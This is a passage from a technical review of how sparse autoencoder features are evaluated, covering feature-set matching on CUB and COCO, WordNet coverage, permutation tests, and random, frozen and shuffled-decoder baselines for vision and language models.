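| B | 3, 4, 5 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.23 |

The algorithm picks A in the first round because all of A's firings are correct. Images 3 and 4 remain in the residual. In the second round, B covers both of them with one false positive. C covers only image 3, and the algorithm also counts C's firings on images 1 and 2 against it because A already covers them. Together, A and B fire on images 1 to 5, which raises F1 from 0.67 to 0.89. No third feature can improve F1, so the algorithm stops.

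Simpler rules do worse here. The two features with the highest individual F1 are A and C, but their combined F1 is still 0.67. If the algorithm used F1 in step 2, A and C would tie in the first round. If it started with C, it would then add B, for a combined F1 of 0.73.

The SAE's matching score is the average of the final F1 over all attributes. The printed formula for this average combines features with "and", but the algorithm uses "or". Combining A and B with "and" would give a score of zero, because they never fire on the same image.

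### What "or" can and cannot repair

Klotz and colleagues motivate FBMP with the example of a "striped belly" split into two features, one for stripes and one for the belly region. Combining these features with "or" would give low precision, because the set would also fire on birds with striped wings and birds with plain bellies. Finding striped bellies would require both features to fire, but even that rule would match a bird with striped wings and a plain, visible belly.

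FBMP suits a different kind of split, in which each feature covers some of the images with the attribute. If the SAE has divided stripes by type of bird, for example, one feature might fire on striped sparrows and another on striped woodpeckers. However, the matching score can't distinguish such features from ones that respond to the heads of striped species, so Klotz and colleagues follow it with TAPAScore, a test on edited images.

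Some of FBMP's advantage over one-to-one matching also comes from how the procedure works. When it uses F1 in step 2, its first choice is the one-to-one match, and it keeps further features only if they raise F1, so its raw score on those images can't be lower. The procedure also chooses and scores each set with the same labels, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using separate data to produce a name and to test it. A set chosen from thousands of features will tend to fit some chance patterns in the images used to choose it.

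### The experiments on CUB and COCO

Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on the class-token vectors of a large CLIP model and a small DINOv2 model. They compared four SAE types (TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU) at six dictionary sizes from 128 to 4,096. All except JumpReLU used 32 active features per image, the average number of attributes in a CUB photograph. They trained separate SAEs on the training images of CUB and COCO, and used COCO's 80 object categories as its attributes. A larger dictionary is more likely to match an attribute by chance, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. All results below include this correction.

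Sets of up to three features matched labelled attributes better than single features did for every SAE type, on both datasets and with both vision models. The gap was especially wide for DINOv2 on CUB, where single features scored poorly at every dictionary size. Choosing features by $F_{0.5}$ generally worked best.

The score depends on how the algorithm chooses features as well as how many it chooses. For Matryoshka SAEs on COCO, Klotz and colleagues compared FBMP with taking the ten features with the highest individual F1. The top-ten method scored 0.08 with 256 features in the dictionary and 0.16 with 2,048, while FBMP scored 0.34 and 0.40. FBMP scored higher because it stops adding features when they no longer help.

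Most of the gain comes from the first three features. When the researchers allowed up to twenty features per attribute for a TopK SAE on CUB, half of the 312 attributes were matched to five or fewer, and very few to more than ten. They consider such large sets a sign that the SAE has not properly learned the attribute. Anyone interpreting the set would also struggle to explain what ten features have in common beyond the label used to select them.

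The best dictionary size on CUB depended on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | Highest score with CLIP | Highest score with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 256 features | 256 features |
| BatchTopK | 512 features | 512 features |
| TopK | 2,048 features | 2,048 features |
| JumpReLU | Still rising at 4,096 | 4,096 features |

Scores were higher on COCO, and they mostly kept rising or levelled off as dictionaries grew. Klotz and colleagues attribute the higher scores to COCO's smaller set of clearly distinct categories, and they attribute the benefit of large dictionaries to its more complex scenes.

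How often features fire may explain part of the pattern on CUB. With 32 active features per image, the average feature in a dictionary of size $n$ fires on $32/n$ of images, while the average attribute appears in about 10% of them. A feature that fires much less often than an attribute appears must have low recall for that attribute. The table shows the highest possible F1 if every feature fired equally often.

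| Dictionary size | Share of images per feature | Highest F1, one feature | Highest F1, up to three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 256 | 12.5% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 512 | 6.3% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 3.1% | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 2,048 | 1.6% | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| 4,096 | 0.8% | 0.14 | 0.38 |

These limits are not strict, because real features differ widely in how often they fire and matching can pick the ones with suitable rates. But they show why a score can fall without features becoming less meaningful. A large dictionary may contain excellent features for narrower properties than the labels describe.

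Firing rates can't be the whole explanation, because TopK SAEs did best at 2,048 features. In another experiment, Klotz and colleagues kept the dictionary at 1,024 features and varied the number active per image from 8 to 128. At 128, the average feature fires on 12.5% of images, close to the rate of the average attribute, yet scores on CUB were highest at 16 or 32 and fell sharply beyond that. Overfitting may also contribute, since the reconstruction error of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on CUB test images grew with dictionary size. CUB has about 6,000 training photographs, so with 4,096 features, the average feature is trained on fewer than 50 images.

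### The linear probe as a reference

For comparison, Klotz and colleagues trained a linear probe for each attribute. The probe is a logistic regression on the vision model's own vector, and it learns from the labels how much weight to give each number in that vector. Klotz and colleagues converted the probe's outputs to yes-or-no predictions and computed F1 as they did for features. On CUB with CLIP, every SAE had a much lower F1 than the probe. The vectors therefore contain more information about the attributes than small sets of SAE features recover.

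The probe is not a strict upper bound, although they call it one. A matched set could in principle beat it, since "or" can join separate groups of images that no single linear boundary captures. The probe can also use cues that merely accompany an attribute, such as the typical look of a striped species. A feature that responded only to visible stripes might score lower than such a probe even though it fits the attribute's name better.

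The gap could arise because the SAE lost the information, or because it spread the information over many features. A second probe, trained on the SAE's complete sparse code, would help distinguish these explanations. If it did as well as the first probe, the information would be present but spread over many features.

Klotz and colleagues also tried a matching method that uses activation strength. On COCO it was competitive with FBMP for small and medium dictionaries, but on CUB its scores were close to zero, and its one-to-one version did worse than an untrained SAE. This seems to conflict with Oikarinen and colleagues' finding that measures using activation strength do best, but they compared measures on neurons and output units, where recording only whether a unit is active or not is a crude summary. In an SAE, the sparsity rule already determines which features are active.

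An average F1 can hide errors that are visible in the top-activating images for some matched features. For COCO's "sports ball", all four top images were tennis scenes, and one had no visible ball. For "orange upperparts" on CUB, three of the four showed birds with orange on the underside, so the matched features had captured the colour but not its location. For "purple underparts", which very few CUB photographs show, none of the four was correct.

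### Tests based on top images or on classes

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, used CUB's labels more simply. They trained an SAE with 3,072 features on CLIP's class token and looked for attributes that recurred in each feature's top-activating images. They call this concept coverage. It is close to measuring precision at the top of the ranking, so it can't detect names that are too broad. Common attributes can also recur by chance. If 80% of photographs show black eyes, four randomly chosen photographs will all show them 41% of the time.

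Two features serve as qualitative examples, but the counts of how often each one fires on every species are more informative than the images. The top images for feature 511 show gulls that are grey above and white below. The feature fires on 29 of 30 photographs of western gulls and almost never on warblers or hummingbirds, but it also fires on 23 of 30 photographs of mallards.

The top images for feature 3067 show a white throat and dark eyes, and Chatzoudis and colleagues interpret the feature as representing an attribute shared by unrelated birds. The counts only partly support this. Four of the five species on which it fires most often are kingfishers. It fires on 60% of ringed kingfishers, but on no more than 10% of the photographs of any species outside the ten with the highest rates. Many other birds have white throats, so its recall for that attribute must be low.

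ImageNet has no attribute labels, but its thousand classes belong to WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts in which "whale", for instance, includes the grey whale and the killer whale. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used this hierarchy to test for broader categories. They take the set $C$ of classes on which a feature fires and find the smallest WordNet category $h$ that contains them all. If $L(h)$ is the set of all ImageNet classes in that category, the feature's ontological coverage is

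$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\lvert C \rvert}{\lvert L(h) \rvert}$$

A feature that fires on both kinds of whale and nothing else would have a coverage of 1. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature from a middle layer of DINOv2 that fires on seven species of bird. ImageNet has 59 bird classes, so the feature's coverage is 7/59, or 0.119. A second measure, the average number of steps from the classes up to $h$, shows how general the category is.

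Olson and colleagues trained a 12,288-feature SAE on the class token at each of DINOv2's 40 layers. Of the 491,520 features, 479 had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random vectors and none of the model's 61,440 original units. In a late layer, 90 features that fired on more than one class had a coverage of exactly 1, including features for whales, warships and woodwind instruments.

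SAE features clearly follow WordNet's categories more often than random directions do, though only about one in a thousand does. The comparison with the original units is less informative because those units are rarely zero, so they may count as active for many classes unless the threshold is strict.

Coverage is also very sensitive to single errors. If a feature for two whale classes also fires on one shark class, the smallest category containing all three might have 300 members, and coverage would fall from 1 to 0.01. Any feature that fires on only one class scores 1. Features for attributes such as stripes score low, because zebras, tigers and bees share no small category. Low coverage is therefore weak evidence that a feature is inconsistent.

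### Matching a patch-level SAE with 24,576 features

Klotz and colleagues' results offer limited guidance for SAEs like the one Stevens and colleagues trained on ImageNet patches. That SAE has 24,576 features, six times as many as Klotz and colleagues' largest. It also learned from the patches of 1.2 million photographs, while Klotz and colleagues' SAEs learned from one vector per image in a much smaller collection. The decline that some of their SAEs showed beyond 256 or 512 features on CUB may be due to the small training set, so it doesn't imply that 24,576 features are too many for ImageNet patches.

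The number of features that can fire on an image also differs. In a class-token SAE with 32 active features, it is at most 32. In a patch-level SAE with 32 active features per patch and 196 patches, an image can have up to 6,272 firings, spread over hundreds or thousands of features. If a feature counts as active whenever it fires on any patch, each feature will be active on many more images. Combining features with "or" makes this worse, because three features that each fire by mistake on 10% of images, independently, will together produce a mistake on about 27%. A patch-level test would need a stricter threshold, and the best values of $\beta$ and $k$ might change with it.

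Labels that outline regions of an image avoid the pooling problem. Beattie and colleagues matched features to ADE20K's classes patch by patch, using average precision, so they needed neither an image score nor a firing threshold. They trained the SAE on ImageNet and used ADE20K only for testing, so a good match shows that a feature carries over to a new set of photographs. But they matched only one feature to each class, so a class that the SAE split among several features would score low.

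They also found that SAEs trained on DINOv3 matched the classes much better than SAEs trained on Perception Encoder, a model trained with text. Klotz and colleagues found no consistent advantage for models trained without text. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs peaked slightly higher on CUB with DINOv2 than with CLIP, but BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs peaked lower. One possible reason is that DINO models, unlike CLIP, are trained directly on their patch vectors, so a patch-level test may favour them.

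The two approaches could be combined, because FBMP needs only yes-or-no labels and feature firings, and both could be recorded for patches instead of images. On Fish-Vista, for example, a researcher could test whether three features together cover the patches of the dorsal fin. CUB has no outlines for its attributes, so the closest equivalent for a striped belly would be to count only firings near the point that marks the belly.

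## Comparing trained features with random ones

A search through thousands of features always returns a best match, even when none of them is related to the attribute. If the best F1 for "striped belly" is 0.20, the feature may detect stripes poorly, or it may have fired on some of the right photographs by luck. To tell these apart, researchers can repeat the search with the labels, the whole SAE, part of the SAE or the vision model randomised, and compare the scores. Each choice of what to randomise tests a different claim.

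### How good a match luck can produce

An SAE with 24,576 features and a dataset with 312 attributes give 7,667,712 feature-attribute pairs. If a random pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing a test, about 7,700 pairs will pass, or roughly 25 for every attribute. A researcher who reports one match per attribute could therefore find a match for all 312 by chance alone.

The best F1 score among random features also rises with the number of features searched. Suppose 50 of 1,000 bird photographs show a striped belly, and each feature fires on its own random set of 50 photographs. The average feature fires on 2.5 of the striped birds, for an F1 of 0.05. The best of 128 such features typically fires on 7 of them (F1 0.14), the best of 4,096 on 9 (0.18) and the best of 24,576 on 10 (0.20).

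Chance produces higher scores when an attribute is rare. If only 5 photographs show the attribute and each feature fires on 5 photographs, the best of 24,576 random features almost always fires on at least 2 of those that show it, which gives an F1 of at least 0.40.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures how much of a score luck can explain:

1. Find the best match for each attribute with the real labels, using the full procedure, including any choice of thresholds or matched sets.
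2. Give each photograph the complete set of 312 labels from another photograph, chosen at random. The attributes keep their frequencies and still occur together as often as before, but they no longer describe the pictures.
3. Repeat the whole search on the shuffled labels and record the best F1 for each attribute.
4. Do this 999 times with different shuffles.
5. Count the shuffles in which an attribute's best F1 was at least as high as with the real labels, add one, and divide by 1,000. The result is the attribute's p-value.

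Step 3 is essential. In the striped-belly example, a given random feature reaches an F1 of 0.20 in about one in 11,000 shuffles, but the best of 24,576 random features reaches it in almost nine out of ten. If a researcher picks the best feature first and then shuffles the labels for that feature alone, an F1 of 0.20 therefore looks like much stronger evidence than it is.

If 312 attributes are tested at the usual 5% level, about 16 would still pass by chance. Dividing 0.05 by 312 gives a safer cutoff of 0.00016, which requires at least 6,239 shuffles to reach. This is manageable for one-to-one matching, because a single matrix multiplication counts the true positives for every feature-attribute pair.

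Passing this test shows only that a feature and an attribute are related, so a feature that recognises one striped species will pass easily. A stricter version shuffles labels only among photographs of the same species. The feature in the earlier example fires on all 60 photographs of species A, 54 of them visibly striped. Shuffling labels within the species still leaves 54 of those photographs labelled striped, so the feature's F1 stays at 0.68 and it fails the test. The same shuffle would lower the F1 of a feature that responds to visible stripes. This version needs labels for individual photographs, since a species-level label is the same for all 60.

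Corrections of this kind can change conclusions. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines scores that compare how two neural networks arrange the same inputs. According to the summary of its result in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models had seemed to agree more, but for several scores that trend largely disappeared after a permutation-based correction.

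### Subtracting the score of an untrained SAE

Klotz and colleagues correct for luck differently. They leave the labels alone and subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, as mentioned earlier:

$$\Delta\text{Match} = \text{Match}_{\text{trained}} - \text{Match}_{\text{untrained}}$$

The untrained SAE's score rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features. This happened on CUB and COCO, with CLIP and DINOv2, and with both one-to-one matching and FBMP.

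An untrained SAE is a stricter baseline than shuffled labels. Its encoder rows are random directions, but its inputs come from a trained vision model, which gives similar pictures similar vectors. A random direction that matches one photograph of a goldfinch will probably match other goldfinches too. Such a feature could pass the label-shuffling test without any SAE training, so subtracting the untrained SAE's score tests whether training the SAE improved on what the vision model already provides.

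The difference between two average scores doesn't show how much of the possible improvement an SAE achieved. An SAE that scores 0.90 against a baseline of 0.40 and one that scores 0.50 against a baseline of zero both beat their baselines by 0.50, but the first covers five-sixths of the distance from its baseline to a perfect score, while the second covers half. Measuring how much the baseline varies between random initializations also requires more than one untrained SAE.

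Differences in firing rate may also distort the comparison. The untrained scores that Klotz and colleagues plot come from a TopK SAE, and other SAE types may spread their firings over features differently. Part of the gap between a JumpReLU SAE and this baseline could therefore reflect how often features fire rather than what they fire on. Adjusting each random feature's threshold until it fires as often as a trained one would rule this out.

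### Which scores notice that an SAE is untrained

Klotz and colleagues also used random baselines to test the scores themselves. If a score measures meaning, it should be clearly lower for an untrained SAE than for a trained one. They computed five scores on CLIP's vectors for trained SAEs, an untrained TopK SAE, and random activations unrelated to the images.

This report has already introduced the matching score (without the subtraction) and the monosemanticity score (MS). TAPAScore measures whether matched features switch on or off correctly when one attribute of an image is edited.

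The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) uses labels to train a classifier that predicts an attribute from SAE features. According to *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), it then measures how the classifier's performance changes as features are removed or added. If one feature carries the attribute, removing it should greatly reduce performance, and adding others should improve it little.

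Centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA), introduced in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), needs no labels. It compares two sets of vectors for the same images, here the vision model's vectors and the SAE's codes. Let $\bar{K}_{ij}$ and $\bar{L}_{ij}$ be the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ in each set, after subtracting an average. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be 1 if $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of $i$ in both sets, and 0 otherwise. Then

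$$A(K, L) = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\,\bar{K}_{ij}\,\bar{L}_{ij} \qquad \text{CKNNA} = \frac{A(K,L)}{\sqrt{A(K,K)\,A(L,L)}}$$

The score is high if the items most alike in one set of vectors are also most alike in the other (*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, 2025).

The table shows how each score changed when Klotz and colleagues replaced the trained SAEs.

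| Score | On CUB | On COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | Clear drop in both random conditions | Clear drop in both |
| TAPAScore | Near zero in both | Near zero in both |
| MS | Little change | Little change |
| FMS | Little change | Drops |
| CKNNA | Higher for the untrained SAE, lower for random activations | Same pattern |

The entry for FMS on COCO follows the paper's main text. The corresponding figure's caption describes both FMS and MS as showing little sensitivity, without excepting COCO.

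The CKNNA result plausibly arises because multiplying vectors by a large random matrix roughly preserves the angles between them. An untrained SAE can therefore keep each image's neighbours without learning anything, while training it to produce a sparse code may disturb them. CKNNA measures how well the SAE preserves the model's geometry, which is reasonable to measure but isn't necessarily related to whether the features are meaningful.

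Pach and colleagues concluded that SAEs raise monosemanticity mainly through sparsity and larger dictionaries. An untrained TopK SAE can be just as sparse and just as large, so it may get much of the same benefit. Every picture in CUB also shows a bird, which leaves less room for MS to drop.

This comparison put MS and FMS at a disadvantage because they describe individual features, and Klotz and colleagues averaged them over all features in an SAE. A low average could hide a group of excellent features. The comparison is also uneven because the trained condition pools four SAE types and six dictionary sizes, while the untrained condition uses only one type. Still, if the average MS is nearly the same for trained and untrained SAEs, MS can't support a claim that one SAE is better than another.

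Passing this comparison is less informative than failing it. An SAE with entirely random weights isn't adapted to the data at all, so a score could distinguish it from a trained SAE without measuring whether the trained features are meaningful.

### Good reconstruction without the right features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built stronger baselines, mainly for SAEs on language models. They first tested whether SAEs find the right features when the true features are known.

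They created artificial activation vectors with 100 numbers each. Every vector was a weighted sum of about 20 directions out of 3,200, which were the true features. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, to match the size and sparsity of the true features. For each true feature, they measured the cosine similarity to the closest direction in the SAE.

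In the first version, all true features were equally common. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although their $R^2$ was about 0.67. Only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction in the BatchTopK SAE.

The second version made some features far more common than others, as they are in real models. All four SAE types reached an $R^2$ of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variation in its input and still miss nearly every rare feature. In most image collections, these could include features for unusual plumage.

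The test crowded 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, and the true features occurred independently, which real ones don't. The task was still possible, since TopK solved the first version. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a published benchmark with more realistic correlations between features. TopK again came closest to the true directions, with an average similarity of 0.64 or 0.83 depending on the number of active features. The other autoencoder types scored between 0.31 and 0.50 but still reached an $R^2$ of 0.77 to 0.89.

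TopK's advantage may not carry over to real models. On a language model, TopK SAEs with frozen random parts came about as close to the performance of fully trained ones as the other SAE types did.

### Freezing part of the SAE

For real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three partly random ones:

- **Frozen decoder:** the features' directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts everything else.
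- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder rows stay random, so training can change only when each feature's threshold is crossed and what the feature adds to the reconstruction.

These baselines are harder to outperform than an untrained SAE because their other parts adapt to the data. If a fully trained SAE doesn't score higher than they do, its score is no evidence that it learned better directions or firing patterns.

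The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model, with 73,728 features per SAE. Besides measuring reconstruction, Korznikov and colleagues ran three tests. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 features and then predicted which of 100 text passages would activate it. For probing, they tested whether a classifier could identify a concept, such as a profession or a language, from one SAE feature. For editing, they swapped feature values between words. For example, a successful edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language Parisians speak as French.

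The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The detailed results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features, averaged over three seeds, are more mixed:

| SAE | $R^2$ | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
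| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract's probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and its editing figure from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline equals the trained SAE on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of $R^2$, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons don't establish that the SAEs are equal. "Nearly match" fairly describes only the best baseline on each test.

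Even so, the gap is small on the probing test, where guessing would score 0.50. The trained SAE beats guessing by 0.22, and the SAE with a frozen decoder beats it by 0.19. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match any concept by chance, as random features do with striped bellies.

The results also depend on whether the encoder or the decoder is frozen. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each feature fires. Interpretability and probing scores are computed from firing patterns, so good scores on both are unsurprising. Freezing the encoder is the relevant control for those two tests, and it lowers scores more. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder features had an interpretability score above 0.7. Editing uses the decoder, and freezing it lowers the editing score from 0.72 to 0.55.

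The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction chosen by training. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the starting directions have essentially no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given true feature, but partial alignment is still possible. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so most of the performance doesn't depend on the extra freedom allowed by the looser limit.

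They chose this baseline after noticing that a JumpReLU SAE's reconstruction had nearly stopped improving after 5% of training, while most of its directions were still close to their random initial values. The directions in the ReLU dictionaries that Chiaburu and colleagues trained on vision models also seem to have stayed close to their initial values.

### What is missing for vision models

No vision study seems to have used the frozen baselines. Korznikov and colleagues ran a small comparison on CLIP, but with fully random SAEs. They compared trained SAEs from layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 with random SAEs of the same design, selecting features that fire on fewer than 0.1% of images. For each feature, they showed images from four points in its activation range, not only the strongest activations.

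Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had a clearer theme than the random ones, while many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The comparison has no scores or blind ratings, so we can't tell from the pictures how often a trained feature has a clearer theme than a random one.

The experiment would be easy to run on CUB. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines with the same data and settings as the SAE under test, scoring them in the same way, using several seeds where possible, and interpreting the gap between the SAE and each baseline separately for each score. For the matching score, the frozen encoder would be the most interesting baseline. Its features are random directions with learned thresholds, so a trained SAE that scored clearly higher would have learned something about which images belong together. A high matching score from the frozen-decoder baseline would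 be less surprising, because its encoder could still learn to fire on striped bellies.

### Swapping the features' directions

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used a simpler control to separate the effects of an SAE's encoder and decoder. He took a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 features and shuffled its decoder, so that each feature kept its firing pattern but received another feature's direction. A second control had random weights and a threshold chosen to match the trained SAE's average number of active features.

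| Benchmark | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, standard set | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, larger set | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling didn't change the scores on the first three benchmarks, because they use only the features' activations, which the decoder doesn't affect. The other three measure the effects of removing or replacing features, so they depend on the directions. In spurious correlation removal, for example, a researcher removes the features linked to gender from a biased classifier of professions and measures how much of the bias disappears.

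To see why, suppose "striped belly" and "water" exchange directions in the toy SAE from the first section. For the patch from the yellow, striped bird, the sparse code is still (0.9, 0.4, 0, 0), so "striped belly" fires as before and its F1 is unchanged. But the reconstruction becomes (0.2, 0.5, 1.2) instead of (1.1, 0.5, 0.3), and the squared error rises from 0.03 to 2.01. Suppressing "striped belly" would now remove the water direction from the activation vector.

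Chanin tested only language models, but the inference holds for any score computed from firing patterns alone. Shuffling a vision SAE's decoder would not change its matching score, MS or automated interpretability score. TAPAScore would also stay the same, because it compares which features fire before and after an image is edited and never uses the decoder. Good results on these scores support the claim that a feature detects striped bellies, but not that the feature's direction represents them. Stevens and colleagues relied on a direction representing its concept when they suppressed "blue feathers".

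Chanin's random SAE scored 0.744 on the standard probing set, where guessing would give about 0.5, and the trained SAE scored 0.858. Someone who saw only the random SAE's score might think it came from a mediocre SAE that had learned something.

A benchmark can pass both controls and still be a poor measure of SAE quality. Chanin counts targeted probe perturbation among the benchmarks that detect the shuffling, but its drop of 0.042 is not large next to the original SAE's standard deviation of 0.029. Spurious correlation removal detects the shuffling clearly, but on synthetic data, where Chanin could construct an SAE with perfect features, it ranked that SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. At some settings, scores on both benchmarks also fell as SAE training progressed.

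### SAEs trained on a random model

The controls so far keep the trained model and randomise something else. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead randomised the weights of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then trained ordinary SAEs on the activations. This tests the claim that a feature reflects something the model learned.

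They replaced the trained weights with random ones that had the same average and spread, either keeping or also replacing the embeddings that turn words into vectors. They also used the models' actual weights from before training. As a negative control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of its embeddings, so a word no longer had a consistent vector. For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features and then had to identify the words that activated them.

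For the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped in many layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap was wider for small models. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar.

Heap and colleagues measured how many different words each feature responded to. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. In the random models, features mostly responded to one word or a few, even in later layers. A feature that fires only on "Tuesday" scores well because it is easy to describe, but finding it doesn't require a trained model.

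In earlier studies, random models scored lower than trained ones. One study found that interpretability scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones, and another found that SAEs extracted far more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues argue that language differs from chess because its concepts already appear sparsely in the input, and a random network may just pass that structure on.

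Vision models could have the same problem. Even if the matrix that turns pixels into patch vectors is random, two yellow patches will tend to get similar vectors. An SAE trained on a random vision model might therefore contain a good "yellow" feature, and a similar feature from CLIP would be weak evidence about what CLIP learned. A feature for "crash in any visual style" should be much harder to get from a random model. Running the same attribute matching on SAEs from the trained and random models would show which attributes depend on the vision model's training.

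Whether this matters depends on the purpose. A biologist who wants to find photographs of yellow birds can use the feature wherever it came from, but a researcher who wants to explain how CLIP recognises goldfinches needs a feature that reflects what CLIP learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which standard brain-scan analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It argues that researchers should test an explanation against explicit alternatives, because several interpretability methods, including SAEs, produce plausible explanations of random networks.

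### Neurons and principal components

Two further comparisons involve nothing random. The first compares SAE features with the model's own neurons, to test the claim that an SAE finds better directions than the ones the model already has. If a neuron matches "striped belly" as well as any SAE feature does, the SAE wasn't needed for that attribute.

Neurons need a fair threshold, however, because many take positive and negative values about equally often. If every value above zero counts as firing, such a neuron fires on about half the images. Its F1 for an attribute found in 10% of images then can't exceed about 0.33, even if its highest values pick out the attribute perfectly. A researcher can avoid this by making each neuron fire as often as a typical SAE feature, testing its negative values as well as its positive ones, or using average precision, which needs no threshold.

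Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation in the activations as possible. It uses the same data as the SAE but has no sparsity requirement and can't produce more directions than the model has dimensions. Comparing the two therefore tests whether a large, sparse dictionary improves on a much older and simpler method. Chiaburu and colleagues cite a study of a small language model in which SAE features were less polysemantic than PCA directions, particularly in earlier layers.

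With 768 dimensions, PCA gives 768 directions, or 1,536 candidates if each direction and its opposite count separately. An SAE with 24,576 features gets sixteen times as many chances to match an attribute by luck. Subtracting each method's score on shuffled labels would correct for that advantage without discarding any features.

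## How many features and images a test needs

Every test of an SAE covers a sample of features, a sample of images and usually a single training run. The claim "a quarter of the features pass" generalizes to all the features in one SAE, "this feature has a recall of 0.60" generalizes to untested photographs, and "Matryoshka SAEs beat TopK SAEs" generalizes to future training runs. A large sample of one kind doesn't make up for a small sample of another. For example, testing one feature on a million photographs can measure its recall precisely but leaves the SAE's other 24,575 features untested.

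### Drawing the features

If every feature has the same chance of being in the sample, the share that passes is a fair estimate for the whole SAE. Many studies draw from a narrower pool. Chiaburu and colleagues computed automated interpretability scores for 200 highly active features, or 1.6% of each dictionary. Gu and colleagues sampled at random, but only after removing features that fire very often, hardly ever or mainly on backgrounds, so their accuracy figures describe only the remaining features. Ranking by activity can also select useless features. In language-model experiments, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) found that choosing the features that fired most often returned ones that were always on, all with "the" as their top word.

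Filtering hides the most when many features are dead (never fire). *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes drawing 300 random features to get about 250 active ones from an SAE on one language model, but 2,000 for the same number from an SAE on another. Dead features can be a bigger problem in vision SAEs. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that with suitable settings, SAEs on all the language models tested had no dead features, but for many vision models most features were dead even with the best settings.

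Whether a feature counts as dead also depends on the test data. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) took language-model features that a public database listed as dead and generated new inputs for them. These inputs activated 62% of the features in one part of the model and 9% in another. A feature that never fires on bird photographs may fire on cars, so a careful report gives the number of images on which the feature did not fire.

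Rare and frequent features can behave very differently, so it helps to sort features into bands by firing frequency and sample each band separately. For example, a researcher might draw 100 features at random from each band.

| Images on which a feature fires | Features in the SAE | Tested | Passed | Estimated passes in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,576 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Below 0.1% | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
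| 0.1% to 1% | 6,000 | 100 | 40 | 2,400 |
| Above 1% | 2,000 | 100 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Total | 24,576 | 300 | 110 | 4,600 |

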